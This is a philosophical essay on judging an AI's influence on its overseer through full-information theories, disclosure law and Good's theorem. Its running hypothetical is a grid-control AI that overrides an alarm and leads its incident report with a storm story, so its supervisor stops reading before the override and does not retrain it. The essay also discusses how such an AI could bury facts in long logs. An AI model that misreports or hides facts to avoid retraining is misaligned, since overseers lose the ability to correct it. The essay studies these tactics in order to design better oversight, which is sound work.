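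By this standard, the supervisor may sometimes follow advice she doesn't fully understand. If a colleague whose competence she has good reason to trust reads the relevant log entries and tells her that the override caused the failure, her decision to retrain the AI is still her own, like a patient's decision to follow a doctor's recommendation. A bare instruction to retrain is different, because she can't meet her informed self and would have to hear it from someone who claimed to know what that self would say. The AI would be well placed to make that claim. If unexplained advice were enough, the AI could say that her informed self would leave it running, and the company would in effect have handed the decision to the AI.

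Shemmer thinks that a version of Railton's theory with this kind of restriction is coherent, but that it no longer fits ordinary ideas about what is good for a person. That is a serious problem for a theory of well-being. It matters less for a test of influence, which can reasonably exclude some good outcomes because nobody could have justified the way they were reached.

### Whether the informed version has any authority

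Loeb (1995) thinks that full-information theories owe their appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory can fully accommodate both. The two could conflict because a person's good should be connected to what they actually care about, which favours staying close to the person as they are, but it should also be free of their ignorance and mistakes, which favours idealising them heavily. In the grid case, a barely informed supervisor would repeat the storm story. One who had learned all of electrical engineering might reach an excellent verdict that the real supervisor would see no reason to accept.

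Connie Rosati raises the same worry in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). As Shemmer reports, she argues that a person could learn what their informed self wants for them and remain unmoved, because they don't regard the informed self as really being them. Rosati also suggests the best reply, which is that the informed standpoint can have authority without belonging to the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better view. Sobel adds that visitors to a town happily ask the locals which restaurants are good, and nobody finds it alienating to discover this way that they like a new dish. The supervisor wanted to know why the power failed, and a version of her who knows the answer addresses that concern without needing a degree in electrical engineering. Loeb's tension therefore seems manageable when the missing facts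 are few and concrete, but it would be much harder to manage for a committee choosing the values of a future AI.

Sobel's paper responds to David Enoch, who asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should consult idealised desires. Enoch compares idealising to charging a watch's battery. We charge it because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it isn't clear what correcting those desires could improve. Enoch concludes that subjectivists (philosophers who think that a person's good depends on their own desires) face a dilemma. Relying on actual desires fits their theory but leads to implausible answers. They get better answers by idealising, but the natural reason to do so is that idealised desires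 track a truth that doesn't depend on desire.

Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, careful testers would make sure the taster was equally hungry each time, have them clean their palate between flavours, and vary the order. These steps improve the taster's grasp of what each flavour is like. The testers needn't assume there is a correct favourite to reach, and they could run the whole procedure blind. Sobel thinks information similarly improves people's grasp of whatever they desire, because a desire based on a false picture is in a sense not a desire for the real thing. Enoch rejected this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

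A full-information test of an AI's influence can be used before they settle the matter. The question of whether the override caused the transformer to fail is like the time on the watch, because there is a fact that the supervisor's verdict should match. The question of how much blackout risk to accept for cheaper electricity is closer to Sobel's case, because even a person with all the facts has to decide how much each thing matters. Enoch also concedes that his argument doesn't work against theorists who want to revise ordinary thinking about value rather than describe it. The full-information test is a proposal of this kind, a rule that a company could adopt.

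But if the supervisor's informed verdict matters only because it tracks the right answer, an AI that already knew the right answer would have no need to consult her. To explain why it should consult her anyway, the company needs a reason besides accuracy, such as that nobody can yet confirm that the AI knows the right answer, or that the decision belongs to her.

The most recent of these objections concerns how anyone could know what the informed person would want. Xuanpu Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio although there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Would the informed David want him to go? Zhuang argues that each possible answer causes trouble for Railton:

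- If we can't tell without already knowing that music is good for David, the account may be circular.
- If we can tell because David is already a fan of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
- If we can tell because David would become a fan once he was informed, this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

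Railton's paper replies to all three. On circularity, he says that certain facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain what Lonnie-Plus wants. Lonnie-Plus's opinion doesn't make the fluids good, so the account doesn't rest on anyone's view of what is good. He claims that a person's good, like their weight, is independent of what they think it is, but not that it is independent of their psychology. The facts that A+ considers include A's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so an informed David would not send the actual David to a field where he would stand bored all evening.

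Zhuang concludes only that the analysis fails in its current version. But the first part of his argument matters more for AI than for Railton. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that connects such theories with a proposal for AI, distinguishes an account of what is good from a procedure for approximating it. Railton offers an account, which could be true even if nobody ever found out what A+ would say. A company that wants to apply the full-information test needs at least a rough procedure. It has one advantage over David's friends, because a supervisor's job description is a far better guide to what she should be trying to achieve than David's behaviour is to whether he would enjoy the festival.

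### From a person's good to an official's decision

All these theories are about what is good for the person choosing, but a correction decision mostly affects other people. Suppose the supervisor recommended buying the AI and would lose a promotion if evidence of a fault became public. If she were fully informed about her own interests, she might well prefer that the fault stay hidden. If the company defined her informed verdict as whatever served her own good, an AI that helped her hide the override would pass the test. Railton accepts that his account can have such results. He says people may have objective interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive, and that the proper objection is a moral one.

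Sobel notes that theories of well-being usually exclude some of a person's informed desires, because people also want things that have nothing to do with how their own lives go. This exclusion makes room for knowing self-sacrifice. A test of influence on overseers has to exclude nearly the opposite group of desires. It should count the supervisor's wish to keep the hospitals supplied but not her wish for a promotion. She also has to foresee what will happen to the region, whereas Sidgwick's person has to foresee how it will feel to get what they want.

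Railton's theory of moral rightness offers one replacement for the person's own good. He asks what would be rational if everyone affected counted equally and full and vivid information were available. To compare two people's interests, he suggests asking whose interest it would matter more to me to satisfy if I were that person. The supervisor's informed self would then have to ask whether the loss to a patient on a ventilator or to a shareholder in the grid company would matter more if it were her own. She would give her own promotion no more weight than anyone else's interests.

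This is still not quite the decision that the company has given her. Suppose the law leaves it to a regulator to set the acceptable risk of a blackout. Even if the supervisor, counting everyone equally and knowing all the facts, concluded that the limit was too strict, she would have no authority to exceed it. An AI that persuaded her to exceed it could not defend itself by saying that she would have agreed with full information. Her informed verdict should therefore be what she would decide if she knew the relevant facts and kept to the purposes and limits of her job. This version of the test will not reveal flaws in the job itself, such as an instruction from the company to consider only its profits. Railton's impartial standard could, which is a reason to judge the job's rules by it even if the supervisor doesn't apply it directly on Friday.

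The supervisor also has less claim to be the best judge here than people have in their private lives. Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do because they learn from the results of their choices, and he expects this to work best where no specialised knowledge is needed. Lonnie could find out that soda agreed with him by drinking it. The supervisor sees few serious outages, needs technical knowledge to understand them, and may never hear from the people who lost power. Her colleagues therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation they can check. She can't simply write in the incident file that her informed self would have wanted it, though that may be an adequate reason for changing one's drink.

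## Which facts the overseer must have

The grid supervisor's informed verdict depends on which facts she is supposed to know. A relevance criterion is a rule for which facts the verdict must take into account. Two companies with different criteria could look at the same outage and report and disagree about whether the AI had influenced its supervisor acceptably.

To compare the criteria, suppose there are six facts about Monday's outage. Before the supervisor learns any of them, she leans towards keeping the AI running, which we score as −2. Facts add points if they favour retraining and subtract points if they favour keeping the AI running. She retrains the AI if the total is above zero.

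- The override (+3): the AI overrode the transformer's temperature alarm.
- The false alarms (−3): technicians had checked the same alarm five times this year and found the transformer cool each time, which makes the override look more sensible. Only the maintenance contractor has this on file, and the AI doesn't know it.
- The replay (+2): if engineers replayed Monday in the manufacturer's simulator, they would see the AI override the alarm even when the transformer really was overheating. Nobody has done this, and it would take two engineers two days.
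- The name (0): a local schoolchild chose the AI's name in a competition, and the company would retire the name if it retrained the AI.
- The limit (+1): the chance of another outage this year is 3%, and the regulator allows 1%.
- The motive (+2): the AI opened its report with the storm because it expected her to stop reading after the first page.

The points show how much each fact would count if she reasoned well. Her real reactions differ in two cases. She is sentimental about the name, which would pull her four points towards keeping the AI running. She doesn't react to small percentages, so the limit wouldn't sway her at all.

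### Facts that would change her mind

Richard Brandt proposed a purely causal criterion of relevance in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A fact is relevant if awareness of it would change what the person is inclined to do or want. Brandt used this criterion in a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational otherwise. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced moods to help the process along.

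This criterion is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand what ought to matter to the supervisor. If she has never thought about false alarms but would change her mind on hearing of them, they count as relevant. Brandt's list of forbidden aids would also make a good rule for incident reports. Under that rule, the AI could describe the override as vividly as it liked, but it couldn't add that every competent engineer would leave the system running.

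However, facts can move people for no good reason. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines wanting tripe for dinner, although the desire wouldn't survive repeated vivid thoughts about where tripe comes from. He also imagines wanting to spend one's life with someone, although the desire wouldn't survive knowing every thought that person had ever had. Hubin sees no reason to give up either desire, since it might fade only because whoever has it is squeamish or insecure. In the grid case, an AI that mentioned the schoolchild's competition at the right moment would be supplying a relevant fact by Brandt's criterion.

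The criterion also leaves out facts that ought to move people but don't. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes someone who reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and desires alcoholic oblivion as much as before. By Brandt's definition the information is irrelevant, so it makes no sense to criticise the drinker for ignoring it. Likewise, the AI could leave out the regulator's limit because the supervisor is numb to small percentages. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life may resist every fact and therefore count as rational. Sennett calls this a serious mistake, because even compulsive eating would then count as rational.

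Brandt's full account is narrower than the simple version, but its restrictions don't solve these problems. Velleman (1988) takes his definition of "all available relevant information" from Brandt, and Murphy notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts. That requirement excludes the replay, which nobody has run, but not the name. Piper also refers to a qualified definition that ties relevant facts to the content of the particular desire. That might exclude a fact that merely distracted the supervisor, but the name belongs to the AI she is thinking of retraining.

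Piper describes another reading that Brandt could have chosen, in which facts matter because they help a person recognise which desires are rational. The supervisor would then disregard the name because she could see that it was irrelevant to running a grid. This seems right, but it requires an account of what makes a fact a good reason, and the causal criterion was meant to avoid needing one.

### Facts that bear on a stated standard

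Hubin's example of an investor suggests that such an account might start from the person's own aims. A friend who wants only to make money asks for advice about shares in Megamotors, which are about to crash. News of the crash would end her desire for the shares, but Hubin thinks buying them is a bad idea because they won't make her any money, not because she would lose the desire. He concludes that we should ask whether a desire should survive the facts, rather than whether it would.

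If a company puts an overseer's aim in writing, any engineer can judge which facts are relevant without studying the overseer's temperament. Suppose the company's policy is to retrain the AI if its decisions make another outage more likely than the regulator allows. A fact is then relevant if it bears on whether the AI meets this standard. The override, the false alarms, the replay and the regulator's limit are relevant, but the name isn't.

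Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, recommend a similar order for designing oversight. They argue that designers should first establish what reference information a judgment needs, meaning something trusted to compare the system's behaviour with, and whether the system's own record can supply it. Designers should then decide who checks the system and how often, and finally who may revise its goal. The standard itself comes from the principal, the person or institution authorised to set that goal.

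Li and colleagues also show that the record of a system's run can't always establish whether the system kept to its goal. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. No monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. For example, a reference in a bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker has to search the literature.

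The grid log also doesn't distinguish a hot transformer from a faulty sensor, since either can appear as a high temperature reading followed by an override. The contractor's file is valuable because it comes from people who checked in person. Someone relying on the log might still judge correctly most of the time, but a company that asked only which log entries were relevant would never come across the file.

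A written standard covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. If the AI had kept outages within the limit by always cutting off the same poor district first, that fact would have no bearing on the policy as written, but it might well lead the company to rewrite the policy. The motive behind the report is also irrelevant to a policy about outages. This criterion therefore works better for applying a standard than for deciding whether to change it.

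A less rigid criterion is that the supervisor must have the facts she would ask for. This lets her judge what matters, and it works well if she already knows roughly what went wrong. But if she believes the storm story, she'll ask which power line came down, and perhaps how likely another outage is, but she has no reason to ask about a temperature alarm. The company could instead ask what she would want to know if she were better informed, but it would then need another criterion for what she should be better informed about.

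### Facts she could be expected to find

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus limits the informed person's knowledge to what the actual person could reach. Full idealisation gives a person perfect information and flawless reasoning. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus objects that someone with both would recognise reasons that we can't reasonably expect the actual person to arrive at. Some idealisation is still necessary. In an example by Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin, and wrongly thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

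Gaus therefore proposes a moderate idealisation. A person has a sufficient reason to do something if and only if a "respectable amount" of good reasoning would lead them to conclude that nothing defeats the reason. In his example, an ordinary person has no reason to cross a bridge that looks unsafe, but a civil engineer has one if they have just finished a study showing that the bridge is much safer than it looks.

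Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, points out that what makes the difference here is the engineer's information. A "respectable amount" of reasoning may be a good enough standard, even if it is vague, but a respectable amount of information is not. Someone who misses an important voicemail can't excuse themselves by saying that they spent six hours on Wikipedia. Tyndal concludes that moderate idealisation needs a rule about which particular information a person is responsible for acquiring. In the rule he sketches, the person must be aware of the decision that the information bears on, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

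- Their society or profession expects people to know it, as Americans expect home buyers to have a house inspected.
- They have learned from a reliable source about a way to find it.
- They have made a commitment that includes knowing it, as when one spouse agrees to manage the family's bills.
- The decision is exceptionally significant and leaves enough time for a thorough investigation.

The supervisor knows that she has a decision to make by Friday. Searching the log for overrides and calling the contractor are presumably normal practice for grid engineers after an outage, and her job requires her to know the regulator's limit. It is harder to say whether she must run the replay. If the manufacturer has told her about the simulator, she is responsible for using it. Otherwise, her responsibility depends on whether a regional outage is exceptional enough to justify two days of work by two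 engineers.

Tyndal worries that without such a rule, people will make authoritarian demands on one another. If someone insists that a person act on a reason, but can't explain why that person should have acquired the information behind it, the demand has no legitimate authority. If the company reprimands the supervisor for keeping the AI running when a replay would have revealed the fault, it owes her an explanation of why she should have known to run one. An AI that told her she had good reason to leave it running, because of facts she couldn't have been expected to look up, would owe her the same kind of explanation.

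This is a sensible limit on what others may demand of the supervisor, but it doesn't determine everything the AI should disclose. The AI could bury the override in a log she had no duty to search, then claim the override wasn't reasonably available. The harder it made the log to read, the fewer facts it would have to report. The company can prevent this by measuring the effort needed to find a fact on the assumption that the AI helps honestly. The AI could report the override in one sentence, so the override would count as reasonably available.

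### Legal standards for investors and patients

Courts have long had to decide what companies must tell shareholders and what doctors must tell patients. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and then offered to buy all its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the sale omitted important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. The US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected a looser standard, which covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, partly because it feared companies would bury shareholders in trivial information.

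A material fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information, but it doesn't have to be one that would have changed the vote. The Court declined to rule that the chairman's position was material as a matter of law, since the document already disclosed that National held a 34% stake and had nominated half of TSC's directors. By the same reasoning, a log entry about the override isn't material if it only repeats what the first page of an incident report makes clear.

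*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the rule to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on both its probability and its magnitude. For the same reason, a supervisor should care about small probabilities when the possible loss is large. For example, a 3% chance of an outage costing 1,000 is an expected loss of 30, which is worse than a certain repair bill of 10.

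The medical cases were about whose judgment decides which facts matter. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on the back of a nineteen-year-old clerk without mentioning a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1%. The patient fell from his hospital bed the next day and became paralysed from the waist down. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that medical custom does not determine what doctors must disclose. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would likely consider the risk significant when deciding about treatment.

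In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a small woman with diabetes told her obstetrician that she was worried about the size of her baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth, but the obstetrician didn't mention it. This happened, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court adopted a standard much like the one in *Canterbury* and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would probably consider it significant. The court also saw little sense in requiring patients to ask the right question, since those who know least about the risks are the least able to ask about them. Similarly, the supervisor who asks only about the power line doesn't know enough to ask the right question.

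These standards avoid both problems with Brandt's. A reasonable supervisor would attach significance to the regulator's limit, even if the real one wouldn't, and none to the AI's name. The addition in *Montgomery* needs more care. A patient may refuse an operation for a sentimental reason because it is her body, but a supervisor who keeps a faulty AI because she likes its name puts other people's electricity at risk. So the company should ask what would matter to a reasonable person in her job, and consider her particular concerns only if they fall within the job's purposes.

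The law also separates the duty to disclose a fact from the effect that disclosure would have had. In *Canterbury*, the court asked whether the surgeon should have disclosed the risk and, separately, whether a prudent person who knew about it would have refused the operation. A patient receives damages only if the answer to both questions is yes. In its simplest reading, the full-information test covers only the second question, so a company that wants its supervisors to receive every material fact also needs a disclosure rule.

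### What the AI knew and intended

Another possible criterion is that the supervisor must have whatever facts the AI itself knows. This would include the override wherever the AI had hidden it, and nobody could blame the AI for leaving out something it had never learned. But the false alarms might be the best evidence in the AI's favour, and the AI doesn't know about them. The criterion would also reward ignorance, because an AI that never checked its own overrides would have less to report. What the AI knew is therefore more useful for judging whether it behaved honestly than for deciding what the supervisor needs. The standard in *Canterbury*, "knows or should know", works better for both purposes.

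Some of what the AI knows is about its own influence: what it was trying to bring about, what it left out, and how it expected the supervisor to react. The supervisor needs these facts to judge how far to rely on the report, even though they wouldn't help an engineer find out why the transformer failed. An AI that hides its aims may also need retraining, even if the storm really did cause the outage.

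An AI's prediction of how its overseer would react to a fact can be evidence that the fact matters. The surgeon in *Canterbury* said that mentioning paralysis might deter patients from surgery they needed, and the obstetrician in *Montgomery* said that most women would ask for a caesarean if she mentioned the risk. Both expected the information to affect the patient's choice. Similarly, if the AI leaves out the override because it predicts that the supervisor would retrain it, it expects the override to matter to her decision. This is the best use of Brandt's criterion. Some true facts may be better left out, but if the AI omits one because it thinks she would overreact, it should have to justify that choice to someone other than itself.

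A complete account of what the AI left out would be almost as long as the log, so it would be enough to report the omissions that the AI expected to affect the overseer's decision. Explaining how it expected her to react is harder, because the explanation changes her reaction. If the AI writes that it expects her to stop after the first page, she'll probably read the second. Disclosing its reasoning need not undermine a good report. If the AI opens with the override because that is the most likely cause, it can tell her so without harm. But if it opens with the storm because it expects her to stop before she reaches the override, the report will have its intended effect only if she doesn't know that reason.

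### Six facts, two verdicts

The table applies each criterion to the six facts. A dash means the criterion leaves that fact out. Every total includes the supervisor's starting score of −2. The first row uses her real reactions, because the causal criterion has no other measure of a fact's importance. The other rows assume she reasons well. The row on reasonable cost follows Tyndal's rule without the condition for exceptional decisions, and assumes nobody has told her about the simulator. The last row uses the standard of a reasonable supervisor, without the addition from *Montgomery*.

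| Facts that count | Override | False alarms | Replay | Name | Limit | Motive | Total | Informed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that would move her | +3 | −3 | +2 | −4 | – | +2 | −2 | Keep running |
| Those that bear on the written policy | +3 | −3 | +2 | – | +1 | – | +1 | Retrain |
| Those she would ask for | – | – | – | – | +1 | – | −1 | Keep running |
| Those she could find at reasonable cost | +3 | −3 | – | – | +1 | – | −1 | Keep running |
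| Those the AI knows | +3 | – | – | 0 | +1 | +2 | +4 | Retrain |
| Those a reasonable supervisor would find significant | +3 | −3 | +2 | – | +1 | +2 | +3 | Retrain |

If the AI persuades her to keep it running, it passes the full-information test under three of the criteria and fails under the other three. Different numbers would change the split, but small changes to a criterion can also reverse the result. If the outage counts as exceptional, Tyndal's rule includes the replay, and the total in that row rises from −1 to +1. If the company copied *Montgomery* completely and counted the supervisor's motive, her fondness for the name, the total in the last row would fall from +3 to −1.

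The criterion based on what the AI knows and the reasonable supervisor's criterion both lead to retraining, but the first leaves out the main evidence in the AI's favour. If the replay had shown that the AI obeys genuine alarms, retraining might have been a mistake, and the first criterion would still have led to it.

The reasonable supervisor's standard seems the best of the six for the test. It includes the evidence on both sides, and it covers the AI's motives without anyone having to foresee them in a policy. Its disadvantage is that someone has to judge what a reasonable supervisor would find significant, and that person needs to know which facts there are to choose from.

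### When only the AI has read the log

In the legal cases, judges applied the standard years after the events, once the parties had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. Basic's denials began in 1977, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988. The grid supervisor has until Friday, and only the AI has read all 40,000 entries. If the AI also decides which entries are significant, it is in effect choosing the evidence used to judge its own conduct.

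Random checks would help very little. If five entries mattered, the supervisor could spend about 67 minutes reading 400 random entries and have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five.

The company can do better by deciding before any outage that certain kinds of log entry always count as significant, such as overrides and disabled alarms. An ordinary search program can then find them with no judgment required. Like a written policy, such a list will miss whatever the people who wrote it didn't foresee, so the AI should be free to add entries to the list but never to remove them. This also works only if the AI has no control over what goes into the log.

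For everything else, the company could give the log and the criterion to a second reviewer, human or AI, who hasn't seen the report. The supervisor would then need to read only the entries where the reviewer's selection differs from the report's. If the reviewer is another AI, it may have learned to predict what she would think is significant instead of what is significant, and two AIs with similar training could miss the same entry. Neither would find the contractor's file by reading the log more carefully, so someone has to call the contractor. The company shouldn't let the AI decide whether that call is worth making.

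## More facts than a person can use

Suppose the company settles which facts count, and on Monday evening an honest AI gives the grid supervisor all of them, including 40,000 log entries, the contractor's file and the regulator's rules. By Friday she could easily make a worse decision than if she had read one good page. A well-known proof shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, which explains much of the appeal of full information as a standard. But the proof assumes a reasoner very different from the supervisor.

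### Good's theorem

Someone who always chooses the action with the best expected result never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. The British statistician I. J. Good published the proof of this theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

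The costs from the audit example can show why. Leaving a faulty AI in charge costs 50, and retraining a sound one costs 20. Suppose there are 100 outages like Monday's, and the AI is faulty in 20 of them. Before deciding whether to retrain it, the supervisor can find out for free whether the AI overrode an alarm, which it did in 18 of the 20 faulty cases and 12 of the 80 sound ones.

| What she learns | Faulty AI | Sound AI | Total cost if she keeps it running | Total cost if she retrains it |
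|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 18 | 12 | 900 | 240 |
| No override | 2 | 68 | 100 | 1,360 |
| All outages | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

If she doesn't look, she has to treat all 100 outages alike, and her better choice is to keep the AI running, at an average cost of 10. If she looks, she can retrain the AI after an override and keep it running otherwise, which costs 240 + 100 = 340 in total, or 3.4 on average.

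She could also look and then ignore what she saw. That would cost 1,000, exactly as before. She has a reason to do something else only in a row where it costs less, so looking can lower the total or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The same reasoning works for any number of actions *A<sub>j</sub>* and any number of possible findings *E<sub>k</sub>*. If *p* is the probability of a finding and *L* is the expected loss from an action, then

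Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*(*E<sub>k</sub>*) min<sub>j</sub> *L*(*A<sub>j</sub>* | *E<sub>k</sub>*) ≤ min<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*(*E<sub>k</sub>*) *L*(*A<sub>j</sub>* | *E<sub>k</sub>*).

On the left she picks the action with the lowest expected loss after each finding, and on the right she picks one action for all of them. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz states the point in terms of gains, where the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever she finds, for example if she learns something irrelevant to her choice, such as the name of the AI's mascot.

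The theorem is about expected outcomes, so she can still be unlucky. In 12 of the 100 outages, learning of the override makes her retrain a sound AI that she would otherwise have left alone.

### Where a human overseer departs from the proof

Information is free in Good's sense only if getting it uses up nothing she values. Reading the log takes 111 hours, and she has other things to check before Friday. This exception is uncontroversial. Neth remarks in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody thinks you have to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner.

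Learning must also leave the supervisor's options as good as they were. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography until a plot summary reveals the villain. Similarly, the supervisor might have the option of diagnosing the outage herself and comparing her diagnosis with the AI's. Once she has read the AI's report, even if it is accurate, her diagnosis is no longer independent and the comparison is less useful.

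In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor puts money in two boxes according to whether she expects you to look out of the window. Looking is free, but on one standard theory of choice you do better not to look, because seeing the weather tells you nothing useful, while having looked changes which box seems best. A capable AI could be in the predictor's position. If it keeps its log differently when it expects the supervisor to read it, her looking is part of the situation she is trying to learn about.

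The assumption that matters most for overload is about how Good's reasoner updates her beliefs. She conditionalizes, meaning that when she learns a fact, she adopts exactly the probabilities she had previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. Neth points out that she must also be certain in advance that she will do this. People have good reason to doubt that they will, since psychologists have documented many ways people misread evidence.

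Neth's example is Ann, who may bet on the second flip of a coin that might be biased either way. She can see the first flip before choosing. If it lands heads, she should think heads 2/3 likely on the second flip, and a small bet that wins or loses $1 then has an expected value of 1/3. But she might read too much into the first flip and take a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present lights that bet is worth (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 10) = −2. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, the value of seeing the flip is

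(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative whenever ε is greater than 1/7. Not betting is worth 0, so an Ann who thinks she has a one in five chance of overreacting should decline to look. She need not overreact in fact, and declining is no sign that she is irrational now.

We can do a similar calculation with the grid numbers. If the supervisor got both rows of the table backwards, keeping the AI after an override and retraining it otherwise, the total cost would be 900 + 1,360 = 2,260, or 22.6 on average. If a week with the log might confuse her enough to do this, looking has a higher expected cost than not looking once the chance of that exceeds 6.6/19.2, or about 34%. Few engineers would get one plain sentence about an override backwards that often, but they might if the same fact were at entry 31,207 and they read it at two in the morning.

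She also needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing rules for how such people should choose. An engineer has imprecise beliefs if she can only say that the AI is "somewhere between 10% and 40% likely" to be at fault.

Finally, Good's result is about whether to inform oneself. Neth notes that the argument doesn't work when one person decides whether another should learn more, as Good observed in 1974. Suppose the AI knows that a technician told it to ignore the alarm, but has no record of the call. If it reports the override, the supervisor will reasonably become more inclined to retrain it, which the AI will expect to be a mistake. By the AI's estimate, a true and relevant fact will have made her decision worse. An AI designed only to get her the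 best expected result may therefore have a reason to keep quiet, so a company that wants disclosure can't rely on the theorem to produce it.

### Too many lives for one judge

Philosophers have raised a more radical version of the problem. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach to a person's good unworkable, and Rosati argued a year later that the idea of a fully informed advisor makes no sense. Rosati describes the ideal that tempts us as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could take in every point of view she would have in each of the lives open to her. The case against it runs roughly as follows:

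1. To be fully informed about a choice between lives, a person must know what each of them would be like from the inside.
2. She can judge some lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. To say which life is better, she has to compare them from a single standpoint.
5. So either nobody can make the comparison, or whoever can is too unlike her to give her verdict.

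Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains the last step with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". Choosing one of these lives develops or stifles part of a person's character, whereas choosing an ice cream flavour doesn't change her taste. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either.

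Sobel considers a way around premise 3, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that crazy88 co-wrote, describes his objections. Suddenly remembering a life, along with many others, may be nothing like having lived it. The process might also drive the advisor insane. And if the designer requires a sane advisor, perhaps no such advisor would still resemble the original person.

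Two further objections in the essay apply even if the process works. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of informed selves, who may disagree. Second, Sobel suspects that an advisor used to being fully informed might judge her ordinary self to be better off dead, much as we might view our own lives after a severe brain injury. Similarly, the supervisor's informed self might conclude that anyone as limited as the real supervisor should hand the grid over to the AI.

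Norlin replies that Rosati is arguing against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. This seems to me the natural reply, except that it needs no advisor.

 

An account that asks only for what the person can know would avoid them, and Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is calm and aware of the available information. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine a fully informed advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible.

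The essay's own reply is a parliament of many versions of the person, each informed by a different course of life, who vote and trade favours. Nobody has to live more than one life, and informed selves who disagree have a way to reach a decision. But no member can compare her life with all the others, so each may misjudge what is good about her own. If most of the possible lives lead to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. The essay defends the parliament only as a way to find out roughly what someone values. These errors may be acceptable for that purpose, though perhaps not for defining what is good for her.

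People have trouble taking in facts one at a time when the facts depend on one another. An ideal reasoner could update on each log entry, forget its wording, and reach the same conclusion in any order. But five false alarms earlier in the year mean little to a supervisor who hasn't yet heard about the override, so she may have discarded them by the time they matter. A summary can present the false alarms and the override together if its writer has seen that they are related.

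How much of this applies to the supervisor depends on premise 1. She can learn most of what she needs to know about Monday from a sentence, without experiencing it herself. The premise applies more strongly when she weighs a blackout for a patient on a ventilator against higher bills for everyone else. It applies most strongly to a committee choosing the values of a future AI, because its members would be choosing among ways of life that none of them has lived.

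### Readers who had too much

The court in *TSC v. Northway* had a more practical worry, that companies would bury their shareholders in trivial information. A grid company that punished its AI for each fact left out of a report would give the AI a reason to bury its supervisor in the same way. The AI could send the whole log and truthfully say that it had concealed nothing, but the supervisor might not read it. Consumers often leave much shorter disclosures unread.

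Experiments suggest that extra information can do harm even when people look at it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of an apartment or eight, and whether participants saw its inner workings or only its answer. The model's predictions were the same in every condition.

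People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers tentatively attributed to information overload. The result is now old and concerns very small models, but it still counts against the assumption that an overseer who sees more of a system will catch more of its errors.

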